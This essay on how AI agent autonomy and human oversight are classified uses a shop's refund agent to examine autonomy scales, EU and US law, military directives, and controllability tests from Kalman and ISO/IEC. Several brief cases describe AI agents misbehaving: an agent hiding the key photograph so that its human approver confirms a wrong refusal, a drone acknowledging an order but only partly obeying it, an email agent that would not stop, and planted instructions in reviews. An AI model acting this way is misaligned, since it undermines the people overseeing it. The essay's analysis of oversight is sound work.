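| SAE, by analogy | Level 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | L4, with the clerk as approver |

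Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds a month and 50 of them are wrong. The clerk has noticed that 40 of the 50 are for items bought in a sale, because the model often refunds the full price instead of the reduced one. If she reads only the 150 refunds a month for sale items and recognises every mistake, she finds 80 per cent of the errors.

Now the shop replaces only the model. The new one also makes 50 mistakes a month, but they follow no pattern, so she can no longer predict where the agent will go wrong. Reading the same 150 refunds now turns up about 7 or 8 errors. To find and correct 40, she would have to read about 800 refunds, more than five times as many. But the agent still pays the same sums, she can still halt it, and its class in each of the five schemes is unchanged.

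A change of context can have a similar effect. Suppose the product pages the agent consults begin to include customer reviews. Someone could plant an instruction in a review, and the models McCauley and colleagues tested followed planted instructions fairly often. If the clerk's screen shows her the complaint but not the product page, she will also struggle to explain a strange refund. The agent again keeps its class, because nobody has changed who acts or who may intervene.

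The shop's old script made payments automatically, and the manager could list every possible outcome beforehand. If the payments appeared on the clerk's screen, the script was also at level 7 with a human on the loop. These schemes classify a system by who acts and who may intervene, so its classification doesn't show how predictable its behaviour is.

### Why a class may leave out the risk

This is a defect only if a class is supposed to measure predictability or risk, and most designers of these scales don't intend that. Zheng and colleagues deliberately define their levels by observable behaviour and decision-making authority instead of a model's details. Definitions that depended on particular models would soon be obsolete, and a company couldn't apply them consistently across its projects. On this view, a class is meant to stay the same when the model changes. The shop's manager can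 use the class to decide whether a clerk must be on duty, and she doesn't want the answer to change with every software update.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats Feng's levels as describing how people and agents divide control, review and responsibility. It uses a separate scale of agency to grade what an agent can affect and whether its actions can be undone. Human approval of an action, such as a bank transfer, doesn't make it reversible.

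The defence is sound, but it means that an agent's class is only one part of a full description. A manager who knows that her agent is at L4 still has to find out how often it errs, on which complaints, and whether the clerk can spot the errors.

### One agent at several levels

A single class may be too coarse even to describe who does what. Nine contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), a language model for mathematics and search, each rated their use of AI in building it, grading 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying the system received L4, where the AI plans and works independently within human goals, while designing the model's architecture received L2. These ratings are the developers' impressions of their own project, but their range suggests that a single level for the whole project would have been misleading.

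The refund agent likewise works at several levels within one complaint. It writes its replies without asking anyone, pays 40 euros under the clerk's supervision, and must refer a claim for 300 euros. Classifying each action separately would solve this problem, but it would produce a list of what the agent may do and who must approve it, which is close to the permissions the shop had already written.

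### An empty place in the loop

A label such as "human in the loop" can also be correct even when the person does nothing useful. Wilson and colleagues call it humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, when a supplier or commentator mentions a human in the loop to make a system look safe without explaining what the person does or whether it helps. They suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim. For example, a clerk who approves 400 refunds a day and catches 5 per cent of the harmful ones has almost no effect, although she is in the loop by any definition.

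Adding a person can make decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, while creative tasks showed gains. The combination also tended to lose where the AI was better than the person, and to gain where it was not. A clerk who is worse than the agent at reading photographs may therefore overrule it mostly when it is right. She may still be useful, because an average is little guide to rare, expensive mistakes, but the shop can't assume that her approval improves the outcome.

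The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described jobs created by automation in which operators had great responsibility and very little to do. Mitchell and colleagues add that scales based on roles leave out how demanding each role is. An approver has to reconstruct a plan she didn't make and judge one step of it, often with no warning, even though "approver" sounds less taxing than "collaborator".

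People may not know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and others in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. For example, a clerk who thinks the software refers every doubtful claim to her, when it refers only those above 100 euros, will not look for doubtful claims below that amount.

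### What a single loop leaves out

Wilson and colleagues attribute part of the problem to confusion between a control loop, in which a person can change what happens, and an information loop, in which a person knows what is happening. Colleagues who keep each other "in the loop" by email are in an information loop. When Endsley and Kiris described people as "out of the loop", they mainly meant that these people had lost track of the situation.

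A person can be in the control loop without being in the information loop, and vice versa. A clerk who must approve every refund but sees only an order number and an amount is in the control loop only. An accountant who reads every complaint but can't stop a refund is in the information loop only. A diagram might show either of them as the human in the loop, although neither can reliably prevent a bad refund.

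*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) replaces the single loop with two, one inside the other. In the inner loop, people and AI do the task. In the outer loop, overseers monitor the work, assess the risks, decide, and intervene if necessary. One person can have a role in both. For example, a radiologist may correct a single wrong diagnosis and also report that the system keeps making the same error. At the shop, cancelling one kettle refund is part of the inner loop, while noticing that the agent mistakes seams for cracks is part of the outer loop.

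Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt that better diagrams are enough. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators actually do in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial tasks to the problems of real installations. For the shop, this would mean watching the clerk work for a week before classifying her as an approver.

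### Using levels to sort risks

Organisations nevertheless use these levels to decide how much scrutiny an agent should get. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) maps Feng's L1 and L2 to low risk, L3 and L4 to medium, and L5 to high. It combines the level with scores from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including data sensitivity, the scale of possible harm and whether actions are reversible. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so that low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger.

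The refund agent's autonomy level alone would make it a medium risk. But "full transaction execution authority" and irreversible actions each score 3. If an assessor thinks that either describes instant refunds of up to 100 euros, the agent moves to the high tier regardless of its autonomy level and needs controls such as validation by a third party.

None of the twelve dimensions concerns how often the agent is wrong or how predictable its errors are, so replacing the model in the earlier example would not change any of the scores. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or context change, but asking the same questions after replacing the model would give the same tier.

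*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, comes closer to measuring what the shop needs to know. An agent earns a level for one class of task by meeting set scores in tests, and loses it automatically if later tests or evidence from live use show that its performance has got worse, for instance after a model upgrade. At the highest level, where the agent may merge and deploy code within a policy, the requirements include signed records of where each product came from and a log that people can replay. The level can still reflect only the performance that someone measures, so if the shop tracked just the total number of wrong refunds, it would miss the change from clustered to scattered errors.

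### Shifting liability as autonomy rises

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, proposes that courts and insurers use its five levels to help decide who pays when an agent causes harm. The levels reflect how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can access. Liability would stay largely with the user at the lower levels and shift towards developers at the higher ones. The paper's summary has this shift begin at levels 3 and 4, but the main text keeps users liable up to level 3 and moves liability away from them at levels 4 and 5.

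The model for this is British law on self-driving vehicles. As Interface describes it, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge from criminal liability for how a car drives itself, and makes the manufacturer or software developer answerable instead. For civil claims, an earlier act from 2018 has insurers compensate the victim quickly and then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. Interface argues that a similar rule for agents would reward developers for building in approval steps and overrides, because an agent that leaves users more control would expose its developer to less liability.

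Interface also acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads when it published the proposal, so nobody knew whether the law worked as intended. The 2024 act also requires official authorisation before a vehicle goes on the road, and agents have no equivalent. And if less control always meant less liability, people might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents, believing that someone else would pay. Interface therefore wants neither side to escape liability entirely, and would keep users responsible for choosing and overseeing an agent with care.

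That risk is greater for agents than for cars, because a passenger normally can't change her car's level, but a shop can often change its agent's. If the shop removed the clerk and the referral of large claims, its agent would move from Feng's L4 to L5. Under a crude version of the rule, the shop would then pass more of the liability to the developer by supervising less. It is also unclear whether the shop is itself a developer, since Interface counts anyone who shapes an agent's functions as one, which could include the shop. A court would have to consider which party could have prevented the particular refund, rather than rely on the agent's level.

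## How laws and military policy classify such systems

Unlike a label such as "human on the loop", a legal class has legal consequences. Depending on the class, a company may have to train the people who oversee the system, a customer may be entitled to a human decision, or a weapon may need senior officials' approval. The refund agent falls into different classes under different laws, because some laws classify systems by who makes the decision and others by how the software acquired its behaviour.

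### Why the refund agent is an AI system in the EU

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The refund agent is therefore an AI system, while the shop's old script, with its three yes-or-no conditions, is not. Both get the same rating on the autonomy scales because both pay refunds without asking anyone.

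The definition adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning it may keep learning while in use. The word "may" makes this optional, as the European Commission confirmed in guidelines published in February 2025. Freezing an agent's model and deleting its memory would therefore not take the agent outside the Act.

Being an AI system has few consequences by itself, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. It is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it serves one of a list of purposes, such as selecting job applicants, grading exams or assessing creditworthiness. Refunds are not on the list, so the main remaining duty is to let customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. But if the shop also used the agent to decide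 which customers were creditworthy enough to pay by instalments, that use would be high-risk.

### What a human overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Whoever oversees the instalment agent must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any decision, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The extent of these measures depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The deployer, here the shop, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

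Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to do their job but sets no standard for how well they do it. A provider could truthfully say it had supplied a clear screen and a working stop button even if the clerk using them caught only 5 per cent of harmful decisions. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

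The duties for the listed purposes were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed a delay because technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

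### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must assess whether a high-risk system conforms to the EU AI Act before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Changes in a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The provider of the instalment agent could therefore describe a monthly retraining, with limits on how far the results may shift, and would need no new assessment as long as the agent stayed within those limits. If the supplier of the underlying model replaced it without notice and the new model misread bank statements, the provider would probably need a new assessment. A deployer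 that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops. If the instalment agent wrongly refuses everyone from one district, those customers never get the chance to repay, so the data it later learns from contain nothing to correct the mistake. These rules apply less clearly to an agent that writes notes into its own memory while its model stays frozen. The notes change its behaviour, so it is arguably learning, even though no one has retrained the model.

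### A refusal that an employee confirms

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Whether a decision counts as automated does not depend on how the software came to behave as it does, so the old script's refusals were as automated as the agent's.

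Suppose the agent mistakes the crack in the kettle's lid for a harmless seam and proposes refusing the customer's 40-euro claim, and a clerk confirms the refusal. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The decision isn't solely automated if the clerk opens the complaint, looks at the photograph and could still pay the claim, but it probably is if she confirms 400 refusals a day from a list of order numbers.

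In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a step before the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA would not disclose in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no one to turn to for an explanation, since the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the decision.

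By analogy, the agent's proposal might be the real decision if the clerk almost always follows it. The analogy is weaker when the shop alone is responsible for both the proposal and the confirmation, because the customer can demand that it explain both. It is stronger if the shop rents the agent from a software firm that won't explain how it works. In either case, a court would need to know what the clerk saw, how long she took and how often she disagreed. If she never disagreed, she may have been careless, or the agent may have been right each time.

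Article 22 may not cover the shop's refusal over the kettle. Forty euros is probably too little for a "similarly significant" effect. Whether the refusal has a legal effect is arguable, because consumer law gives the customer remedies for faulty goods and the refusal doesn't remove them. Article 22 would more plausibly cover a refusal of 3,000 euros.

California defines human involvement more precisely. Regulations under its consumer privacy act, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output and use it to decide, reviews it together with any other relevant information,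 and has the authority to change the decision.

A clerk who sees only an order number fails the second condition, even if she is well trained and free to refuse. A clerk who reads every file passes even if she always agrees with the agent, though under the SCHUFA reasoning a European court might still ask whether she relies too heavily on the agent's proposals. A kettle refund is almost certainly not a significant decision in California either, so the shop would have no duties under these rules, however its clerk worked.

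### Who selects the target

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets, such as a particular tank formation, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype that lets an operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

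Just Security roughly matches the semi-autonomous class to "human in the loop" and the operator-supervised class to "human on the loop". By analogy, the refund agent is operator-supervised for payments of up to 100 euros and semi-autonomous for larger ones.

The match is rough because selecting a target and being able to stop an attack are different powers. Under the directive, a "fire and forget" missile can count as semi-autonomous if the operator's procedures maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the targets she selected. She may be unable to recall it after launch. The operator of a supervised autonomous weapon does not select individual targets but can stop the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore leave its operator with less control after launch than a supervised autonomous one.

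The directive requires weapons of every class to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It permits autonomous weapons, so this can't mean that a person must approve each attack. However, a weapon must complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

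The class determines who must approve the weapon. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some operator-supervised ones, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

If a weapon is changed after its first operational tests, the directive requires testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. An approved weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. An unchanged weapon may therefore need a new review if it will operate in a sufficiently different environment. The shop could apply the same rule to an agent that it tested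 on complaints about kettles and now wants to use for complaints about furniture.

Part of the testing would be difficult to apply to a language model. Testers must identify new "operating states" and examine how the weapon moves between them. This works for a machine that is either searching, tracking or firing, but an agent that reads free text has no comparable list of states.

### Changes to US policy in 2026

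The Pentagon has begun to revise this policy. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed for *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report published by NDTV. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisages others "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

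A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If this became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase on its own, but it could still interpret what the phrase means.

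### When the agent chooses what the human sees

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a commander may approve every strike and still decide very little. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic is concerned with language-model agents in the early steps, which would combine reports from drones, satellites, patrols and intercepted messages into one picture.

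In one of her examples, a commander says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and tells an agent to find out which. The agent searches the sensor data, finds that three cameras recorded a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and names the most probable truck. In older systems, someone had to program such a search in advance.

Davidovic argues that the features that make these agents useful also move decisions away from people. An agent with initiative decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a human. It interprets conflicting reports and the rules it works under. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes, so its interpretation of her intention gradually replaces the intention itself. Because it remembers earlier events, it may treat two apparently identical situations differently, and an observer can't tell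 whether it made a mistake or knew something the observer didn't.

People want human judgment in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, responsibility and human dignity. Davidovic proposes a minimum that all of them share. Someone's judgment must help explain why this target was struck and not another. The mission's purpose and the data that identified the target usually explain this. She concludes that if an agent has interpreted both, a person's final approval explains little. She compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left his alibi out of the file. We would explain the wrongful charge by the officer's omission rather than the prosecutor's signature.

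The shop's clerk could be in the same position. Suppose the customer sends three photographs of her kettle, and only one shows the crack. If the agent forwards only the other two to the clerk and proposes a refusal, the clerk can examine them carefully and still confirm the wrong decision.

Davidovic argues that the intentions of the people who designed and tested the agent are too remote to explain a particular strike. Davidovic also argues that nobody can monitor so much processing in real time without another AI, which would itself have to interpret that processing.

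A more serious difficulty is that the argument seems to apply to human staff too. Commanders have always worked from summaries by analysts who chose what to leave out, and we don't usually conclude that the commanders exercised no judgment. Davidovic could respond that a superior can question an analyst and hold her responsible. That is a reason to make agents' selections open to inspection, but it doesn't show that approval is worthless whenever an agent made the selection. If the clerk can open all three photographs and has time to, her judgment is again part of the explanation.

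Part of the shift also depends on design. Davidovic claims that the model has to interpret even the explicit rules that programmers write for consulting a human. This is true of rules given to the model as instructions, but not of a check in the harness, such as one that sends every claim above 100 euros to the clerk whatever the model produces. Her own recommendations include controls that no language model interprets. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents for this work, and she supports her case with argument rather than measurement.

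The argument holds where the approver can't check the underlying evidence in time, which is plausible with hundreds of sensors but much less so with a single device such as a kettle. It also exposes a gap in Directive 3000.09. A weapon that identifies and prioritises targets still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects them, and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. An agent that only prepares the information operators rely on could therefore influence every strike without triggering a senior review.

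### Scoring control instead of classifying it

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes to measure control continuously instead of classifying a military agent once. His score covers six ways of losing control. An agent may misread an instruction, accept a correction without changing its behaviour, or hold to its own beliefs against the operator's. It may also use up its allowance of irreversible actions in small steps, or drift away from what the operator thinks it is doing. And the agents in a group may stop responding as they react to one another. Each aspect gets a value from 0 to 1, and the score is the lowest:

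$$\text{CQS} = \min(n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4, n_5, n_6)$$

The value for corrections is the change in behaviour that followed divided by the change the operator wanted. If the shop's manager tells the agent to cut goodwill payments by 50 per cent and it cuts them by 20 per cent, the value is 0.4. Agents work normally above a score of 0.8, face more checks between 0.6 and 0.8, and may take only reversible actions below 0.6. Below 0.4 every action needs explicit authorisation, and below 0.2 the agents fall back on a predefined safe behaviour.

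Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false data that leads three of them to wrongly identify a valuable target, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, which restricts all the drones to reversible actions until the commander resets that drone's beliefs.

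The restriction, though, results from the gap between the drone's beliefs and the commander's, which produces the score of 0.58, and not from the drone's disobedience. Sahoo divides the drone's ratio of 0.4 by a target of 0.6, so without that gap the score would have been 0.67, and a drone that had ignored most of an order could have gone on taking irreversible actions. Continuous measurement is a sensible aim, but this score depends heavily on thresholds that no one has tested in practice.

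### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

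Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Their draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but states still disagree about what this requires. Davidovic objects that the experts had more deterministic systems in mind when drafting it, in which one could trace a person's intention to the result.

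The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those that are unpredictable and those that directly target people. The first ban would prohibit a weapon because of how it behaves, whatever role a human had. Negotiators would have to decide how predictable a weapon must be to be allowed. Meanwhile, existing humanitarian law continues to apply, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

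### Singapore's guidance for companies that deploy agents

The most directly relevant advice for the shop is in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The framework is guidance, not law, and is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. It covers the refund agent regardless of how much money is at stake.

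IMDA recommends that deployers first assess the risks and limit an agent's tools and access. They should make people accountable by dividing responsibilities clearly within the company and with its suppliers. They should test the agent before launch, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it, because they can't anticipate every risk. They should also tell users what the agent can do, and train employees who work with it so that those employees keep their own skills.

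Like Shajari, IMDA separates what an agent may do from how independently it acts. Its levels of human involvement follow Feng and colleagues' roles, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes, but it doesn't prescribe a level. It acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, so it recommends human approval at significant points, such as irreversible actions or payments above a set amount, and regular audits of whether the approvals still work.

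IMDA suggests detecting automation bias by monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If the shop's clerk approves 400 refunds in two seconds each, she can't have read the complaints. The override rate alone is as hard to interpret as an approval rate. IMDA also recommends procedures for managing changes, since a small change can have a large effect in a complex system.

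### Which rules react when the model changes

The regimes differ in whether they depend on the human's powers, on the system's capacity to change, or on both.

| Regime | What brings a system in | Human role | Effect of changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Inference, then a high-risk purpose | Able to understand, override and stop it | New assessment if the change was unforeseen and affects compliance or purpose |
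| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision that is solely automated | Real influence on the decision | None directly |
| California | Technology that replaces people in significant decisions | Able to interpret, review and change the result | None directly |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon with autonomous functions | "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Retesting, sometimes a new senior review |
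| UN draft | A weapon that selects and attacks targets | "Context-appropriate" judgment and control | Not settled |
| Singapore's guidance | Any deployed agent | Approval at significant points | Monitoring and change management |

The GDPR and California's rules classify systems by what powers the human has. The AI Act defines AI by how the system works, but its high-risk rules cover both human oversight and later changes to the system. Directive 3000.09 and Singapore's guidance also cover both. None of them requires a system to keep learning before it counts as AI or as autonomous.

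The difference matters if the shop's supplier replaces the model with one whose mistakes are harder to predict, which did not change the system's rating on the autonomy scales. The AI Act could require a new assessment if the use is high-risk, and a comparable change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms could require a new review.

Under the privacy rules, the new model matters only through its effect on the clerk. California requires a reviewer to know how to interpret the output. A clerk who had learned where the old model made mistakes may not know where the new one does, so she could no longer count as involved in the decision, even with the same screen and authority as before.

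## Engineering tests: can the system be observed and commanded

A law can require a stop button, but it takes engineering tests to find out whether a system responds to its operator. Since about 1960, engineers have had an exact test for machines whose equations they know. A looser test, based on named states and commands, now exists for AI systems. The refund agent's harness can pass it, but the model inside the harness is much harder to test this way.

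### Kalman's test for linear systems

The exact test comes from the engineer Rudolf Kalman and starts from the idea of a system's state. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes the state as the least information about a system's past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. For a cart that rolls without friction on a straight track, the state is its position and velocity. Anyone who knows both can predict the cart's path under any given force without knowing how the cart got there.

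Gilbert (1963) quotes Kalman's definition of a controllable system as one that some control action can take from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time. The test applies to linear systems, which obey an equation of the form

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

Here $x$ lists the $n$ numbers that make up the state, $\dot{x}$ is their rate of change, and $u$ is the input. The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, and $B$ describes how the input pushes it. As Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, explains, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix

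$$[\,B,\; AB,\; A^2B,\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

has rank $n$, which means that its columns point in $n$ independent directions. $B$ gives the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately. $AB$ gives the directions in which the system's own motion then carries that push, and so on. Terms beyond $A^{n-1}B$ never add a new direction.

For the cart, position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and the velocity stays the same unless something pushes the cart, so

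$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a motor accelerates the cart, the input acts on the velocity, and $B$ is the column $(0, 1)$. Multiplying gives $AB = (1, 0)$. The two columns side by side are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 2, so the cart passes. The motor changes the velocity directly and the position through the velocity.

Now let the input act on the position instead, so that $B = (1, 0)$. Then $AB = (0, 0)$, and the matrix

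$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 1, so the system fails. This is the situation of someone who can slide a box along a conveyor belt but can't change the belt's speed. She can move the box to any point, but no amount of pushing will bring the belt to rest.

A system can also be uncontrollable even when every variable responds to the input. University of Newcastle's *Controllability* describes a two-capacitor circuit whose input can bring either voltage to any value, but the two voltages are always equal. A shop would have the same difficulty if its only control over the agent were a generosity setting that raised payments for kettles and toasters together. It could get either payment right, but not both if they should differ.

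### What outputs reveal

Kalman paired this test with one for observability, which checks whether the state can be worked out from the outputs. If $C$ describes what a sensor measures, the matrix with rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ must have rank $n$. With a position sensor, the rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the cart passes because successive positions reveal its velocity. With only a speedometer, the rows are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the cart fails because the readings show how far it has travelled but not where it is.

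Kalman proved that testing a linear system from outside, by applying inputs and recording outputs, identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. One of his examples is a circuit containing a coil and a capacitor, chosen so that their effects cancel. If the circuit starts at rest, the current always equals the applied voltage, so measurements at the terminals can't distinguish it from a one-ohm resistor, even though the coil and capacitor are storing energy. The theorem doesn't cover language models, which aren't linear, but a shop that tests its agent by sending complaints and reading replies can likewise miss behaviour that those complaints don't trigger.

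### Why the test does not carry over to the agent

To calculate a rank, someone must first specify the state variables and the numbers in $A$ and $B$. The result shows only whether a suitable input exists. Peet points out in *Controllability* that the test does not show how to find that input. According to Peet, a linear system that can reach a state can also reach it arbitrarily fast, but only because the equation puts no limit on the size of the input.

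The refund agent's context is something like a state. If the model, the tools and the agent's memory stay the same, the context determines the probability of each possible next output. But a context of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take $10^{5000}$ different values, and the model's response to it isn't linear, so there are no matrices $A$ and $B$ from which to calculate a rank.

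An agent that is controllable in Kalman's sense might still not satisfy the shop, because his definition requires only that some input can steer the system, regardless of who supplies it. If, for any given output, some text exists that would lead the model to produce it, a customer could send that text as easily as the manager could. The shop wants an agent that follows the manager's instructions and resists a customer's demand for 150 euros, so a useful test has to specify whose commands count.

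### States and commands in the ISO/IEC specification

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), an international specification, sets out such a test. It uses the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, a general vocabulary for AI, where controllability is the property that allows a controller to intervene in a system's functioning. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so a customer is not a controller, however well she steers the replies. Under this definition an AI system doesn't control itself, so the specification treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one providing the AI and the other providing the control. In the refund agent, these are roughly the model and the harness.

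A state in this specification is much coarser than in Kalman's theory. It is a stage of operation, such as "paused", that designers define by dividing a continuous range of internal values into a few named stages. ISO/IEC recommends that each state mean something to the business, last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people, and be reachable through a defined set of operations.

A controller can command a transition between states, the system can make one automatically when some condition holds, or an outside event can force one. The specification distinguishes conditions that are sufficient for a transition from those that are only necessary. Pressing "stop" should be sufficient to halt the refund agent. A clerk's approval is necessary for a refund of 300 euros but not sufficient, because the bank's system may be down. When a transition fails, the system can return to its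 earlier state and try again, which takes extra time.

The other main terms describe how a controller acts on the system:

| Term | Meaning | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the interface where someone can apply a control | The stop switch, the approval button, the refund limit |
| Span of control | The control points that serve a particular purpose | For limiting losses, the stop switch and the refund limit |
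| Transfer of control | A change of controller | One clerk hands the approval screen to the next |
| Cost of control | The resources used and the effects on the surroundings | Ten minutes of a clerk's time, and customers who wait until morning |

Transferring control doesn't change what the agent does. When one clerk goes home, she releases her control points and a colleague takes them over, but neither has given a command. ISO/IEC recommends that such interventions stay within reasonable limits of time, energy and complexity, and interrupt both sides as little as possible.

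### Two conditions for controllability

According to ISO/IEC, an AI system can be controllable if it meets two conditions. It must be able to show its states to a controller in a way that lets her control it, and to accept and execute her instructions so that they cause transitions between states. These conditions loosely correspond to observability and controllability in Kalman's theory, but without the calculation.

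Control can exist without being effective. To be effective, it must at least serve a specific purpose with acceptable side effects, use the correct span of control, and work as intended. Suppose the clerk wants to end a run of wrong kettle refunds. If she halts the whole agent, the refunds end, but every other customer has to wait, which the shop may or may not find acceptable. If she lowers the limit for toasters by mistake, the software will execute her command correctly, but the kettle refunds will continue.

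The specification also defines an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or execute feasible instructions. Possible causes include a lost connection, a defect, a lack of resources and a security problem. Summer Yue's email agent came close to this state when the messages from her phone failed to stop it. An agent that pays wrong refunds all afternoon but stops as soon as someone tells it to is not out of control by this definition.

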